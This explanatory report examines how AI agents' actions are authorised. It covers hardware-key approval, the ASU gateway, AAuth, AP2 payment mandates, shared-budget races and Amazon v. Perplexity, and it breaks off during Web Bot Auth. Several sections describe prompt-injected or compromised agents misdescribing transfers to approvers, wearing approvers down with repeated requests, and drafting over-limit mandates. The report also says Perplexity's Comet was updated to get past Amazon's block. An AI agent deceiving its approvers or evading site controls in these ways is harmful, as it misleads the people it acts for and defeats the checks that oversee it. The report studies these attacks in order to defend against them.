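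Manufacturers usually install the same attestation key in a large batch of devices, so that websites can't use it to track individual owners. The attestation therefore identifies the device's make and model but not its owner. It contains no information about the computer the device is plugged into, and the service normally receives it only at registration, not with each approval.

### Signing a single action

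If Auth0 sends a random challenge, as in an ordinary login, and Ben touches his key, the signature proves only that his key took part in a login at that moment. Only Auth0's records connect that login to the $500,000 transfer. Kaul claims that the design provides non-repudiation, meaning proof that would prevent Ben from later denying his approval, but an auditor who does not trust Auth0's records would need a signature that covers the transfer itself.

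Yubico moved towards this on 21 July 2026 with version 5.8 of the YubiKey's firmware, the software built into the key. An article on the FIDO Alliance's website distinguishes logging in from approving one action, such as an agent's change to a database. For approving actions, the firmware supports a proposed WebAuthn extension called previewSign. It lets an application have the key sign a transaction or document, producing an ordinary digital signature that other software can check.

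The firmware can also produce many public keys without exposing the private ones. Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys* explains that applications can combine this with previewSign to create signing keys that nobody can link to each other. Two companies could then each check Ben's signatures without being able to tell from the keys that they were dealing with the same person.

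Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* marks previewSign as "Preview only", so developers can try it but should expect changes. Owners can't update the firmware of an existing YubiKey, so a company would have to buy new ones. The same firmware fully supports Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard in which the browser itself displays the payee and amount and includes them in the data that the key signs. This standard would suit a purchase in Ben's browser better than a transfer that an agent starts on a server.

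Yubico has also developed Role Delegation Tokens, which it describes as authorisations that a person signs with a YubiKey, each for a specific action with a defined scope and limits (Yubico, 2026). Delinea, which sells software for controlling access to sensitive systems, would check them before an agent's work continues. The companies planned to offer the combination to early customers from the second quarter of 2026. A Role Delegation Token could be better evidence than a token from Auth0, because Ben's own key would have signed the terms. Yubico's product chief concedes that hardware proof alone is "a signature with no enforcement point". The announcement contains no test results.

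### The missing screen

A YubiKey has no screen, so Ben reads about the transfer on his phone or computer, and the key signs whatever data that device sends it. If the device shows a payment of $5,000 to a familiar supplier but sends the key the hash of a $500,000 transfer to a stranger, the signature is still valid. The signature proves that somebody approved something with Ben's key, but not what they saw. The previewSign extension does not change this, because the key still can't display what it signs.

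The text can also be wrong before it reaches the screen, because Auth0 displays the details that the agent's software sends. If the consent engine copies them from the actual transfer, Ben can rely on them as far as he trusts the engine, but if the language model writes them, a prompt injection could make it describe the transfer falsely. Kaul doesn't specify which component writes the message "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X".

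European rules already require a bank's authentication code for a remote payment to depend on the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and the code must stop working if either changes. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, extend this idea to every kind of agent action. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that follows.

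### Binding the approval to the exact action

Kodathala and colleagues, who work at the company Sports Vision AI, built a system called Agent Step-Up (ASU) to test this. It places a gateway between the agent and the services it uses. The gateway runs on a separate computer and holds the credentials for those services, so the agent can't go around it. With ASU, the transfer would work like this:

1. The agent sends the proposed transfer to the gateway.
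2. The gateway converts it into a standard description, D, that includes the payee, the amount and every other detail. It then computes h = SHA-256(D), a hash that changes if anyone alters a single digit of the amount.
3. The gateway's policy requires approval for this transfer, so it stores D and gives the agent only an identifier.
4. Ben opens a page that comes directly from the gateway to his phone. It shows a card generated from D. The agent's explanation appears separately, in a collapsed box labelled as untrusted.
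5. The gateway computes a challenge from h, the identifier and a random number that it uses only once. Ben's phone verifies him and signs the challenge with a passkey.
6. When the agent returns with the identifier, the gateway carries out the stored transfer and marks the approval as used. If the agent sends different details, the gateway refuses.

The design is meant to prevent an agent from misleading the approver, reusing an approval or carrying out a different action from the one approved. Because the challenge depends on the transfer, the design works with ordinary passkey signatures, so a company could bind approvals to actions with its existing YubiKeys without waiting for previewSign. The signature is also a receipt that an auditor can check with Ben's public key, without access to the gateway.

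Kodathala and colleagues do not claim to have invented this kind of binding, which an approval design from Microsoft and the signed purchase mandates of the Agent Payments Protocol already have. Many developer tools lack it. The team audited ten such tools and could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms. Three fully tied the approval to the action, one did so partly, and four allowed the action to change after approval. By the team's reading, none of the tools produced a signed record that an outsider could verify. The audit did not include IBM's watsonx.

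### Tests and proofs of ASU

The team ran 27,108 scripted trials in which a compromised agent tried to carry out a harmful action. Four of the attacks took place after approval. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, and none succeeded against ASU.

The team also used AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks and prompt injections, to create 609 combinations in which the agent lied about what it was doing. In a separate experiment, 15 language models from nine companies acted as approvers and judged 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests. Some companies already let a model approve actions, as Anthropic does in auto mode. The results show how much depends on who writes the text:

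| Test | Agent's own description | Card from the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed against a simulated approver who compares the text with the task perfectly | 54% | 3% |
| Attacks that succeed against a simulated approver who believes the agent's explanation | 54% | 54%, or 5% if the card omits the explanation |
| Harmful requests that language models refuse | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that language models refuse | 0% | 16% |

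Most of the refusals in the last row resulted from how the team built the test. The sample messages contained placeholder text, which appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. Of the models' 103 refusals, 88 cited the placeholder, and without those the refusal rate would be about 2%. The card still has a drawback, since an approver who sees more details has more to object to.

The approvers in these tests were simulated, with rules and error rates that the team assumed, so the figures don't show how often Ben would catch a false transfer. Real approvers also get tired, as Claude Code's users do. When a simulated agent sent repeated requests, one of them succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, even though ASU limits the number of requests.

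The separate device made almost no difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature, gave the same result as ASU in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed because ASU also let approvers allow similar actions in future. The team never simulated an attacker who controlled the computer's display, so the results don't rule out a benefit from hardware keys. They do suggest that a company worried about a deceptive agent should first fix what the approver sees. A hardware key helps more when an intruder may control the computer, or when the company has to prove the approval to somebody else.

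Kodathala and colleagues also analysed ASU and six weaker designs with Tamarin, a program that either proves a property of a protocol or finds an attack that breaks it. They checked 53 statements, some of which they expected to be false, and every result matched their expectations. Tamarin proved that each approval leads to at most one execution. It also proved that ASU carries out an action under an approval only if the person approved that action, but this proof depends on three assumptions:

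- The approver decides from the trusted part of the card and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the rightful person can register the first key for an account.
- The page shows the same action that the key signs.

When the team removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The third assumption is needed because the hardware key has no screen, so Ben has to rely on the gateway's page to see what he is signing. If somebody took over that page, the receipt would still prove which transfer Ben's key had signed, but not that he had seen that transfer. ASU makes this less likely by isolating the page from the agent. Closing the gap completely would require a signing device with its own trusted display.

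The team chose both the attacks and the defence, and each simulated attacker used only one technique per scenario, so a more flexible attacker might do better. The code and data are public, so others can repeat the tests. ASU is still a research system, and the paper does not report any company using it.

### AAuth and who describes the request

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) approaches the display problem differently. Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, proposes a separate protocol for agents. Each agent signs every request with its own key, so none of its credentials are bearer tokens. A person or an organisation chooses a "person server", which represents them to other services and asks for their approval when necessary. Approval is optional, and some requests need only the agent's identity.

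If Ben's bank supported AAuth, it could answer the agent's request with a signed token describing the access required. The agent would send this token to the employer's person server. If Ben needed to approve the request, the person server would either notify him directly or give the agent a web address and a code to pass on to him. The agent would check for the result, much as in CIBA, and then receive a token that works only with its own key.

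The screen that Ben sees may contain text from both the bank and the agent. Hardt requires the person server to show him which words are the agent's, and forbids it to base a decision only on the agent's account if the bank has described the same operation. CIBA has no comparable rules. Even under Hardt's rules, the bank's text may describe only a general permission, such as "make payments", in which case Ben still doesn't see the exact transfer.

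Ben can also question the agent before he decides. Hardt's example is "Why do you need write access to my calendar?" The agent can explain, withdraw the request or ask for less. The person server must limit the number of rounds, and the recommended limit is five. Their exchange could help Ben understand an unusual payment, but a compromised agent can use its answers to persuade him. The person server therefore has to label these answers as the agent's words too.

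The person server signs the resulting token, so the bank has to trust that server's claim that Ben agreed, whereas ASU's receipt contains a signature from Ben's own passkey. The bank may also learn less about the agent, because in the three AAuth modes that involve a person server, the tokens a service reads do not contain the agent's identifier.

AAuth is an individual Internet-Draft, last revised on 25 September 2026. *How AAuth Brings Human Approval Into AI Agent Authorization* describes Jiménez's July test of an earlier version, with a mock agent and a test service that returns a user's profile. The agent displayed a QR code and waited, and the person server gave the user ten minutes to approve. The test showed that the exchange works, but it used the project's own software and a person server run by Hellō, Hardt's company. Jiménez is cautious about whether other companies will adopt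 the protocol, because everyone involved would have to change their identity systems.

An agent can also ask its person server before it does something that no outside service controls, such as writing a file. In that case the only description of the action comes from the agent, and a compromised agent could ignore a refusal.

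## Authority to spend under the Agent Payments Protocol

When Ben approved the $500,000 transfer, its payee and amount were already fixed. A shopper may instead want to give an instruction on Monday and let an agent choose when to buy later that week. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers both situations. It turns the shopper's instruction into signed documents called mandates, which a merchant and a bank can check before any money moves.

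Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and the first version dealt mainly with purchases that the user confirms on the spot. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added purchases made while the user is away. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analysed the security of this version in *Beyond the Mandate*. They found no complete public deployment, so they built their own.

### The mandates and their signatures

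AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. The shopping agent finds products and assembles a basket, and the merchant sells the products. The credential provider, which could be the user's bank or digital wallet, releases the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what they are about to authorise. Any role except the trusted surface may use a language model. The designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and require ordinary code to do all the checks.

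The protocol has two kinds of mandate, one for the basket and one for the payment. Each can be closed, meaning it covers one final purchase, or open, meaning it sets limits for a purchase the agent will make later.

| Mandate | Main contents | Signed for | Sent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The merchant's signed basket and a hash of it | The user if present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
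| Closed Payment Mandate | Payee, amount, card and the same hash | The user if present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, card network, processor |
| Open Checkout Mandate | Acceptable products and merchants, and the agent's public key | The user | Merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on the payment, the agent's public key and a hash of the open Checkout Mandate | The user | Credential provider, card network, processor |

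The merchant first signs a statement of the items and the price. Both closed mandates contain a hash of that statement, which links them to the same basket. If the merchant later raised the price, or somebody attached the payment to a different basket, the hashes would no longer match.

Either the user or the company that provides the agent can produce the user's authorising signature. The user signs with a key linked to a digital credential, such as a payment card in a wallet app. The company signs with its own key after showing the user the details and getting consent. In that case, the merchant or bank has to trust the company, much as a bank using AAuth would have to trust the person server.

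### A purchase that Ana confirms on the spot

Suppose Ana asks her assistant for a pair of running shoes and waits for the result.

1. The assistant assembles a basket, and the merchant signs it: one pair, $112 in total.
2. The assistant picks one of the cards that Ana's credential provider offers. It drafts both closed mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows Ana the basket and the payment. She confirms with her fingerprint, and it signs the mandates.
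4. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the basket it signed and starts the payment.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and collects the money. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

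Since Ana sees the final basket herself, an ordinary checkout page could often do the same job, as the specification acknowledges. The mandates are more useful when she is away.

### "Buy these shoes for under $120 before Friday"

Ana gives this instruction on Monday. The assistant drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate, and Ana confirms them on the trusted surface. Both contain the assistant's public key, so a stolen copy is useless without the matching private key. DPoP protects access tokens in the same way. Ana then closes the app.

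On Wednesday the price falls to $112. The merchant signs a basket, and the assistant signs the two closed mandates with its own key. Each closed mandate includes a hash of the open mandate it relies on. The merchant receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates, and the credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. Both check the signatures and compare the purchase with the limits.

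AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the available limits. Ana's instruction might become:

| Ana's wish | Limit in the mandates | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| "These shoes" | One item, with the product number for that model and size | Merchant |
| "Under $120" | At most 11,999 cents, in US dollars | Credential provider, card network, processor |
| "Before Friday" | Payment no later than Thursday at 23:59:59 | Credential provider, card network, processor |
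| From a shop she knows | A list of merchants, which can appear in both mandates | All of them |

The merchant therefore checks the shoes without necessarily seeing Ana's price limit, and the bank checks the price without seeing what she bought. This protects her privacy. It may also save her money, because a merchant who knew she would pay $119.99 would have less reason to offer $112. The protection is weaker if the merchant is its own payment processor, since the processor has to check the payment limits.

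The documentation defines the price limit in whole cents, but its short example gives a maximum of 100.50. The total budget limit appears in dollars. A program that confused cents with dollars would be wrong by a factor of 100.

The product limit requires the basket to contain exactly the listed items in the listed quantities, so the assistant cannot add a pair of socks. Ana can list several acceptable colours, and the assistant may then buy the item in any one of them.

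### The parts of the wish that no one can check

Ana may have meant that the shoes should cost less than $120 before shipping. AP2 limits the total amount charged, so a $115 pair with $10 shipping would fail. She may also need to wear the shoes on Friday, but the date limit applies only to the payment, and the current specification has no limit for the delivery date. Companies can define new limits, but a merchant or bank has to reject a mandate that contains a limit it doesn't understand, so a delivery limit would work only where the merchant had already adopted it.

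If Ana sent a photo of "these shoes", the assistant has to find the product number, and the merchant can check only that it sold that product. If the assistant confused the road version with the trail version, the mandate would specify the wrong shoes. Some wishes also depend on judgement, such as whether the shoes are comfortable or the price is likely to fall further by Thursday. If an instruction is too vague, the merchant can refuse to proceed until Ana returns to confirm the final basket.

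The limits can also be wrong. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a user wanted a camera for at most $50. Misleading information from a merchant led the agent to draft a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who could receive the money. A software update had weakened the agent's safeguard, which failed to flag the mandate. The trusted surface presented the extra $30 as headroom, the user approved it, and the $80 purchase passed every check.

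Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, flag any missing restriction and reject a limit higher than the user's own. That last check requires the surface to get Ana's limit from somewhere other than the agent, perhaps from a field that she fills in herself. With a correct limit, AP2 prevents a manipulated assistant from wasting more than $119.99 of Ana's money on this task.

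### Replayed mandates

A program that gets no answer to a payment request may send it again, and a thief who finds a closed mandate in a debugging log might reuse it. If the merchant or bank accepted the same mandate twice, Ana would pay twice. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and two colleagues at eBay tested a remedy for the first version of AP2 by running simulated attacks against a test service.

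A service that checked only a mandate's signature and expiry time stopped none of the attacks. One added check gives each mandate a unique number and rejects any number that has already been used. It stopped repeated purchases but not mandates redirected to another merchant or task. A second added check compares a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permission with the one in the mandate. It stopped the redirected mandates but not the repeated purchases. Together, the two added checks stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second.

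Both checks are exact comparisons, so a perfect score is less surprising than it would be for a fraud detector. The score depends on every server sharing the same up-to-date list of used numbers, which is harder to guarantee across several data centres than in a simulation. Lan and colleagues also point out that neither check stops a manipulated agent from using a valid mandate for a purchase its user wouldn't want.

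### Two agents and one budget

AP2 also lets Ana authorise repeated purchases up to a total budget. Suppose she has $150 left for clothes, and her assistant runs two sub-agents, one looking for a coat and one for boots. Both read the remaining budget at the same moment. Each then finds an item for $100, confirms that the price is within the $150, and pays. Together they have spent $200, which is $50 over the budget.

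The records may not show the overspending. Each sub-agent reads the $150 balance, subtracts $100, and writes back $50. The second write replaces the first, so the budget appears to have $50 left after $200 of spending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes this error, and *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents that each check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. Better checks by each agent would not help, because neither can detect what the other is about to spend.

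Single-use mandates don't solve this either. The coat and the boots have separate closed mandates, and each is used only once. Several other methods produce different results:

| Method | What happens to the two $100 purchases |
|---|---|
| Each sub-agent checks the balance itself | Both succeed, for a total of $200 |
| Each closed mandate works only once | Both succeed, for a total of $200 |
| Each sub-agent gets a fixed share of $75 | Neither succeeds, although the budget could pay for one |
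| A central ledger reserves the money before each payment | The first succeeds, and the second finds only $50 and fails |

A reservation works only if the ledger reads the balance and sets the money aside in one uninterruptible step. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for the company ChainIT in which a service reserves the amount this way, then issues a short-lived credential for that exact transaction. The credential stops working once the payment goes through.

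*Token Budgets* (2026) tested several such safeguards on the money that agents spend on calls to a language model. Three agents ran at the same time on a shared budget. Without a safeguard they overspent in all 30 trials, and with each of four safeguards they never did. But in one version, every call reserved 31 units from a budget of 60 and used only 1, so the safeguard let only one agent proceed even though there was enough money for all three. Payments with a known price would avoid most of this problem, but a hotel booking with unknown extras might not.

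When a payment gets no answer, the ledger also has to keep the money reserved until the payment system confirms that it did not, and will not, take it. Suppose the ledger instead releases the $100 reserved for the coat after a minute without a response. If the payment was only slow, buying the boots can then take spending over the budget. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* shows that no waiting time is long enough to rule this out.

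AP2 requires whoever checks a budget to add up the earlier payments, but it does not specify a shared ledger or a reservation step. If Ana's mandate allows cards from two providers, each provider might know only about its own payments. The specification forbids the shopping agent from reusing a single-purchase mandate unless it has received a signed rejection. Credential providers and processors may refuse overlapping purchases but don't have to, so the stricter duty falls on the agent, which the specification treats as a possible attacker. Ordinary code around the agent's key can enforce the rule, but a bank that wants to be sure should keep its own ledger.

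### Visa's protocol and the identity of the agent

AP2 does not require a merchant to know or trust the agent, because the mandates are supposed to limit what any agent can do. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, instead starts by identifying the agent. A recognised shopping agent signs its web requests with its own key, and the merchant looks up the public key to check the signature. This helps the merchant distinguish the agent from a malicious bot and tell whether it is there to browse or pay. The protocol does not settle whether a merchant has to admit such an agent, a question Amazon and Perplexity have taken to court. A merchant could use both protocols, Visa's to recognise Ana's assistant and AP2 to check that Ana allowed the purchase. In *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, McConvey (2026) reports on an effort to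 connect the three companies' systems. Merchants may need it, since PYMNTS expects no single protocol to win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026).

### The FIDO Alliance's work

Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which wants to turn it and similar proposals into common standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced two lines of work on 28 April 2026. A new agent authentication group, with chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta, is developing ways for agents to identify themselves and for users to delegate authority to them. The existing payments group, with chairs from Visa and Mastercard, is writing specifications for purchases by agents.

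The payments group is starting from AP2 and from Verifiable Intent, a compatible framework that Mastercard developed with Google. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, members will evaluate and develop these contributions further, so the final standard may differ from the current AP2. In *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards*, a World Economic Forum article from 18 September 2026, FIDO's chief executive said the industry still had to establish such standards.

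Card companies are also working on this through EMVCo, which maintains the specifications for chip cards. EMVCo has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the framework would give merchants, card issuers and networks access to information about what the consumer authorised, which they don't routinely exchange today.

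### Mandates in a European identity wallet

European Union law requires each member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds identity documents and other credentials, and it could serve as AP2's trusted surface. AP2 already describes how a wallet can sign mandates through OpenID for Verifiable Presentations, a protocol the European wallets also use. Ana's assistant would send the wallet a request containing the mandates, and the wallet would show her the details and sign them with the key tied to one of her credentials. A bank would then need to trust the issuer of that credential rather than every company that makes a shopping agent.

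The request has the same display problem as a security key without a screen. In AP2's example of buying a rabbit for $150, the request contains one block of text for the confirmation screen and a separate block with the mandates. The agent assembles both, so the wallet has to make sure that they agree.

European rules for remote payments require the payer's approval to be tied to the exact amount and payee. Ana's wallet can do this if she confirms the purchase on the spot. When she signs an open mandate, however, she may know only the maximum price and a list of possible shops. Banks and regulators would have to decide when that satisfies the requirement.

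After signing, the wallet gives the mandates to the assistant, which stores them. AP2 suggests that a wallet could also help Ana manage the mandates she has issued, which would be useful if she changed her mind on Tuesday, but it doesn't specify how. For now, AP2 relies mainly on short expiry times and on the shopping agent to let her manage active mandates. Its sample open mandates last one hour, but the one for Ana's shoes has to last until Thursday night. If she cancels it only in the assistant, a compromised assistant could keep a copy and use it until then. The credential format allows a status field that a bank could use to check whether she had cancelled the mandate, but AP2 doesn't require one.

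### What the signatures settle in a dispute

Suppose Ana tells her bank that she never ordered the shoes. An investigator can recompute the hash of the basket, check both sets of mandates and confirm that the receipts belong to those mandates. If everything matches, the records show which product and price the merchant offered, which limits the signer approved and which key completed the purchase. They are strong evidence against a merchant who charged more than the agreed price, and they also protect an honest merchant from a customer who denies a purchase they approved.

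How strongly the mandate binds Ana depends on who signed it. If her wallet did, the signature was made with her own key. If the agent's provider signed, the mandate proves only that the provider recorded her consent, and the provider may have an interest in the outcome. Neither signature proves what the screen displayed, and the same is true of a signature from a security key.

The evidence is also spread across several companies. The merchant has the Checkout Mandate and the bank has the Payment Mandate, but the current version of the protocol gives the bank no automatic way to request the Checkout Mandate. The merchant and the bank must keep the mandates in their original encoding, because even a change in formatting would alter the hashes. Aviv and colleagues warn that if Ana bought through a marketplace, the mandates may name only the marketplace and not the seller who set the terms or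 sent the goods.

AP2 leaves disputes to the payment networks, and the hardest case may be one in which nobody broke a rule. Ana asked for the road version of her shoes, but the assistant finds the trail version for $112, puts its product number in the mandate and buys it on Wednesday. Ana has approved a screen that named the trail version, the merchant delivers what it sold, and the bank pays an amount within the limit. The mandates have no field for her original request, so she would need the assistant's conversation log to show the mistake. Even with the log, AP2 does not determine whether she, the assistant's provider or somebody else should bear the loss. For shoes, the merchant's return policy will probably settle the matter first, but a non-refundable flight would be harder to resolve.

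## Amazon v. Perplexity and agents on other companies' sites

A payment mandate can show that a shopper allowed a purchase, but the shop may not want to deal with the shopper's agent. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an optional Assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. The case produced the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on how anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

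### What Amazon alleged and Perplexity answered

Amazon's lawyers described the history of the dispute in a letter dated 31 October, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025). In November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. It agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the companies had settled on terms. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's Assistant working in customers' own accounts. Amazon asked Perplexity to make the Assistant identify itself, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the Assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block.

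Browsers normally identify themselves through the user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for instance in this string, and to stay on the public parts of the site. Amazon says Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, so its activity looked like a person's. This alone is weak evidence of a disguise, because Comet uses the same open-source code as Chrome and many browsers built on that code send almost the same string. If Amazon's account is right, the update that got past Amazon's block is much better evidence that Perplexity did not want Amazon to recognise the Assistant.

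Amazon also argued that the Assistant gives customers a worse service. For example, it said the Assistant may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. In its letter, Amazon cites reports that prompt injection works on Comet, and points out that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed in support of Perplexity, replies that a customer's Amazon password stays on the customer's own computer. Both statements can be true, since Perplexity's terms may allow it to collect data that its software doesn't collect.

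Perplexity argues that the Assistant acts on the user's behalf. It told the appeals court that an agent shopping on Amazon behaves no differently from a person with a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). It also accused Amazon of trying to protect its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, Atkins (2026) reports in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Amazon does have money at stake, because an agent that goes straight to the right product skips the sponsored listings. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* puts Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue at about $68.6 billion.

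### The rulings under US anti-hacking law

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking with criminal and civil penalties. To win a civil claim of this kind, a company has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had, and so obtained information. The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon also relied on a similar California law.

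An earlier case against Power Ventures appeared to support Amazon. Power Ventures ran a service that gathered people's social media accounts in one place and acted on Facebook with their permission. Facebook demanded that it stop and blocked the service, but Power Ventures continued, and in 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held it liable. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney followed that case and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), her injunction barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it while considering Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon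 for Now* (2026)).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction, in an opinion that depends on how Comet works. When a customer asks the Assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) set out the court's reasoning:

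1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one who accesses Amazon.
2. In an earlier case, *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court had read "access" as entering a computer system or a part of one. Perplexity does not enter Amazon's system by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.
3. The customer is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.
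4. Courts should read an unclear criminal law narrowly. Amazon's reading might make criminals of people who simply use an AI browser.

California's law defines access more broadly, but it too applies only to a person who causes unauthorised access, so that claim failed for the same reason.

Since Perplexity had not, in the court's view, accessed Amazon's computers, the court did not need to decide whether a customer could authorise what Amazon had forbidden under the CFAA. Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. The opinion covers only Comet's interactions with Amazon on the evidence then before the court, and Ropes & Gray think that an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts a shop directly might be treated differently. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) stresses that the court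 also declined to say whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws.

If customers are the ones accessing Amazon, they may also bear the legal risk. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them. A criminal case against an ordinary shopper seems unlikely to succeed after *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court held that using permitted access for an improper purpose does not violate the CFAA. A claim for breach of Amazon's terms is more plausible, though Amazon could more simply close the customer's account.

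### Where the case stands

Amazon asked the appeals court to rehear the case on 18 August. The court refused on 10 September, leaving in place its August ruling that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The case is now back in the district court, which has not yet fully decided it. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on what Perplexity's servers do, so new evidence about them could reopen the hacking claims.

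The appeals court expressly left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray point to the data company hiQ, which won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn but later lost on breach of contract and accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. But hiQ had broken its own agreement, whereas Comet's users are the Amazon customers, so Amazon will have to show that Perplexity is itself bound by the terms or is responsible for its users' breaches.

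Amazon has also begun blocking Muse, the assistant made by Meta, a much larger company than Perplexity. Since 20 September, people who send Muse to Amazon have seen a notice that an unauthorised agent is violating the terms they accepted. Constantin reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse and that Meta had declined. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says it keeps such details in secure storage, where Muse can use them without reading them.

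### The user's permission and the site's

Suppose Ana wants Comet to reorder her printer ink. She is entitled to log in to her Amazon account, and Amazon does not ask which browser she uses or whether a relative clicks for her. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. For someone whose disability makes websites hard to use, an agent may be the only practical way to shop alone. If Amazon can veto this tool, it can also veto one that compares prices or hides advertisements. EFF argues that a criminal law against computer break-ins is a poor basis for such a veto.

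Amazon's best reply is that Ana can share her own authority but cannot give Perplexity rights over Amazon's servers. An agent also differs from a helpful relative, because one software update changes every copy's behaviour and one prompt injection may work on thousands of accounts. Ana can't easily judge that risk, and Amazon has to deal with the mistaken orders and returns. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon said site owners are entitled, and best placed, to guard against such agents (MLex (2026)). Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision not to take part (Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*).

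Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves seems easier to justify than its power to refuse them. A shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can slow it down, or ask Ana to confirm a purchase, without taking away her choice of tool. But Amazon uses identification to exclude agents. If Perplexity had labelled the Assistant honestly, Amazon could have blocked it in August 2025, so Perplexity had a strong reason not to label it, and better identification technology does not remove that reason.

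### How Web Bot Auth works

Any program can write "Chrome", or the name of a respectable agent, in its user-agent string. Web Bot Auth replaces this claim with a signature that a site can check. Suppose Ana's assistant runs on its operator's servers at assistant.example and visits shop.example:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a file at a standard location on its own domain.
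2. When the assistant requests a page, its software signs selected parts of the request and adds the signature, along with the address of the operator's key file.
3. The shop, or a network company such as Cloudflare that filters its traffic, fetches the file and finds the right key. It can keep a copy for later visits.
4. It checks the signature, the shop's name and the times. If all are correct, the request came from somebody with assistant.example's private key.
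5. The shop applies its own policy, which may be to admit the agent, limit it or turn it away.

The signed information might look like this:

| Part | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature agent | assistant.example | Shows where to find the keys |
| Authority | shop.example | Stops another site from reusing the signature |
| Created and expires | 14:00:00 and 14:01:00 | Limits reuse to one minute |
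| Key identifier | A hash of the public key | Selects the key from the file |
| Tag | web-bot-auth | Stops the use of a signature made for another purpose |

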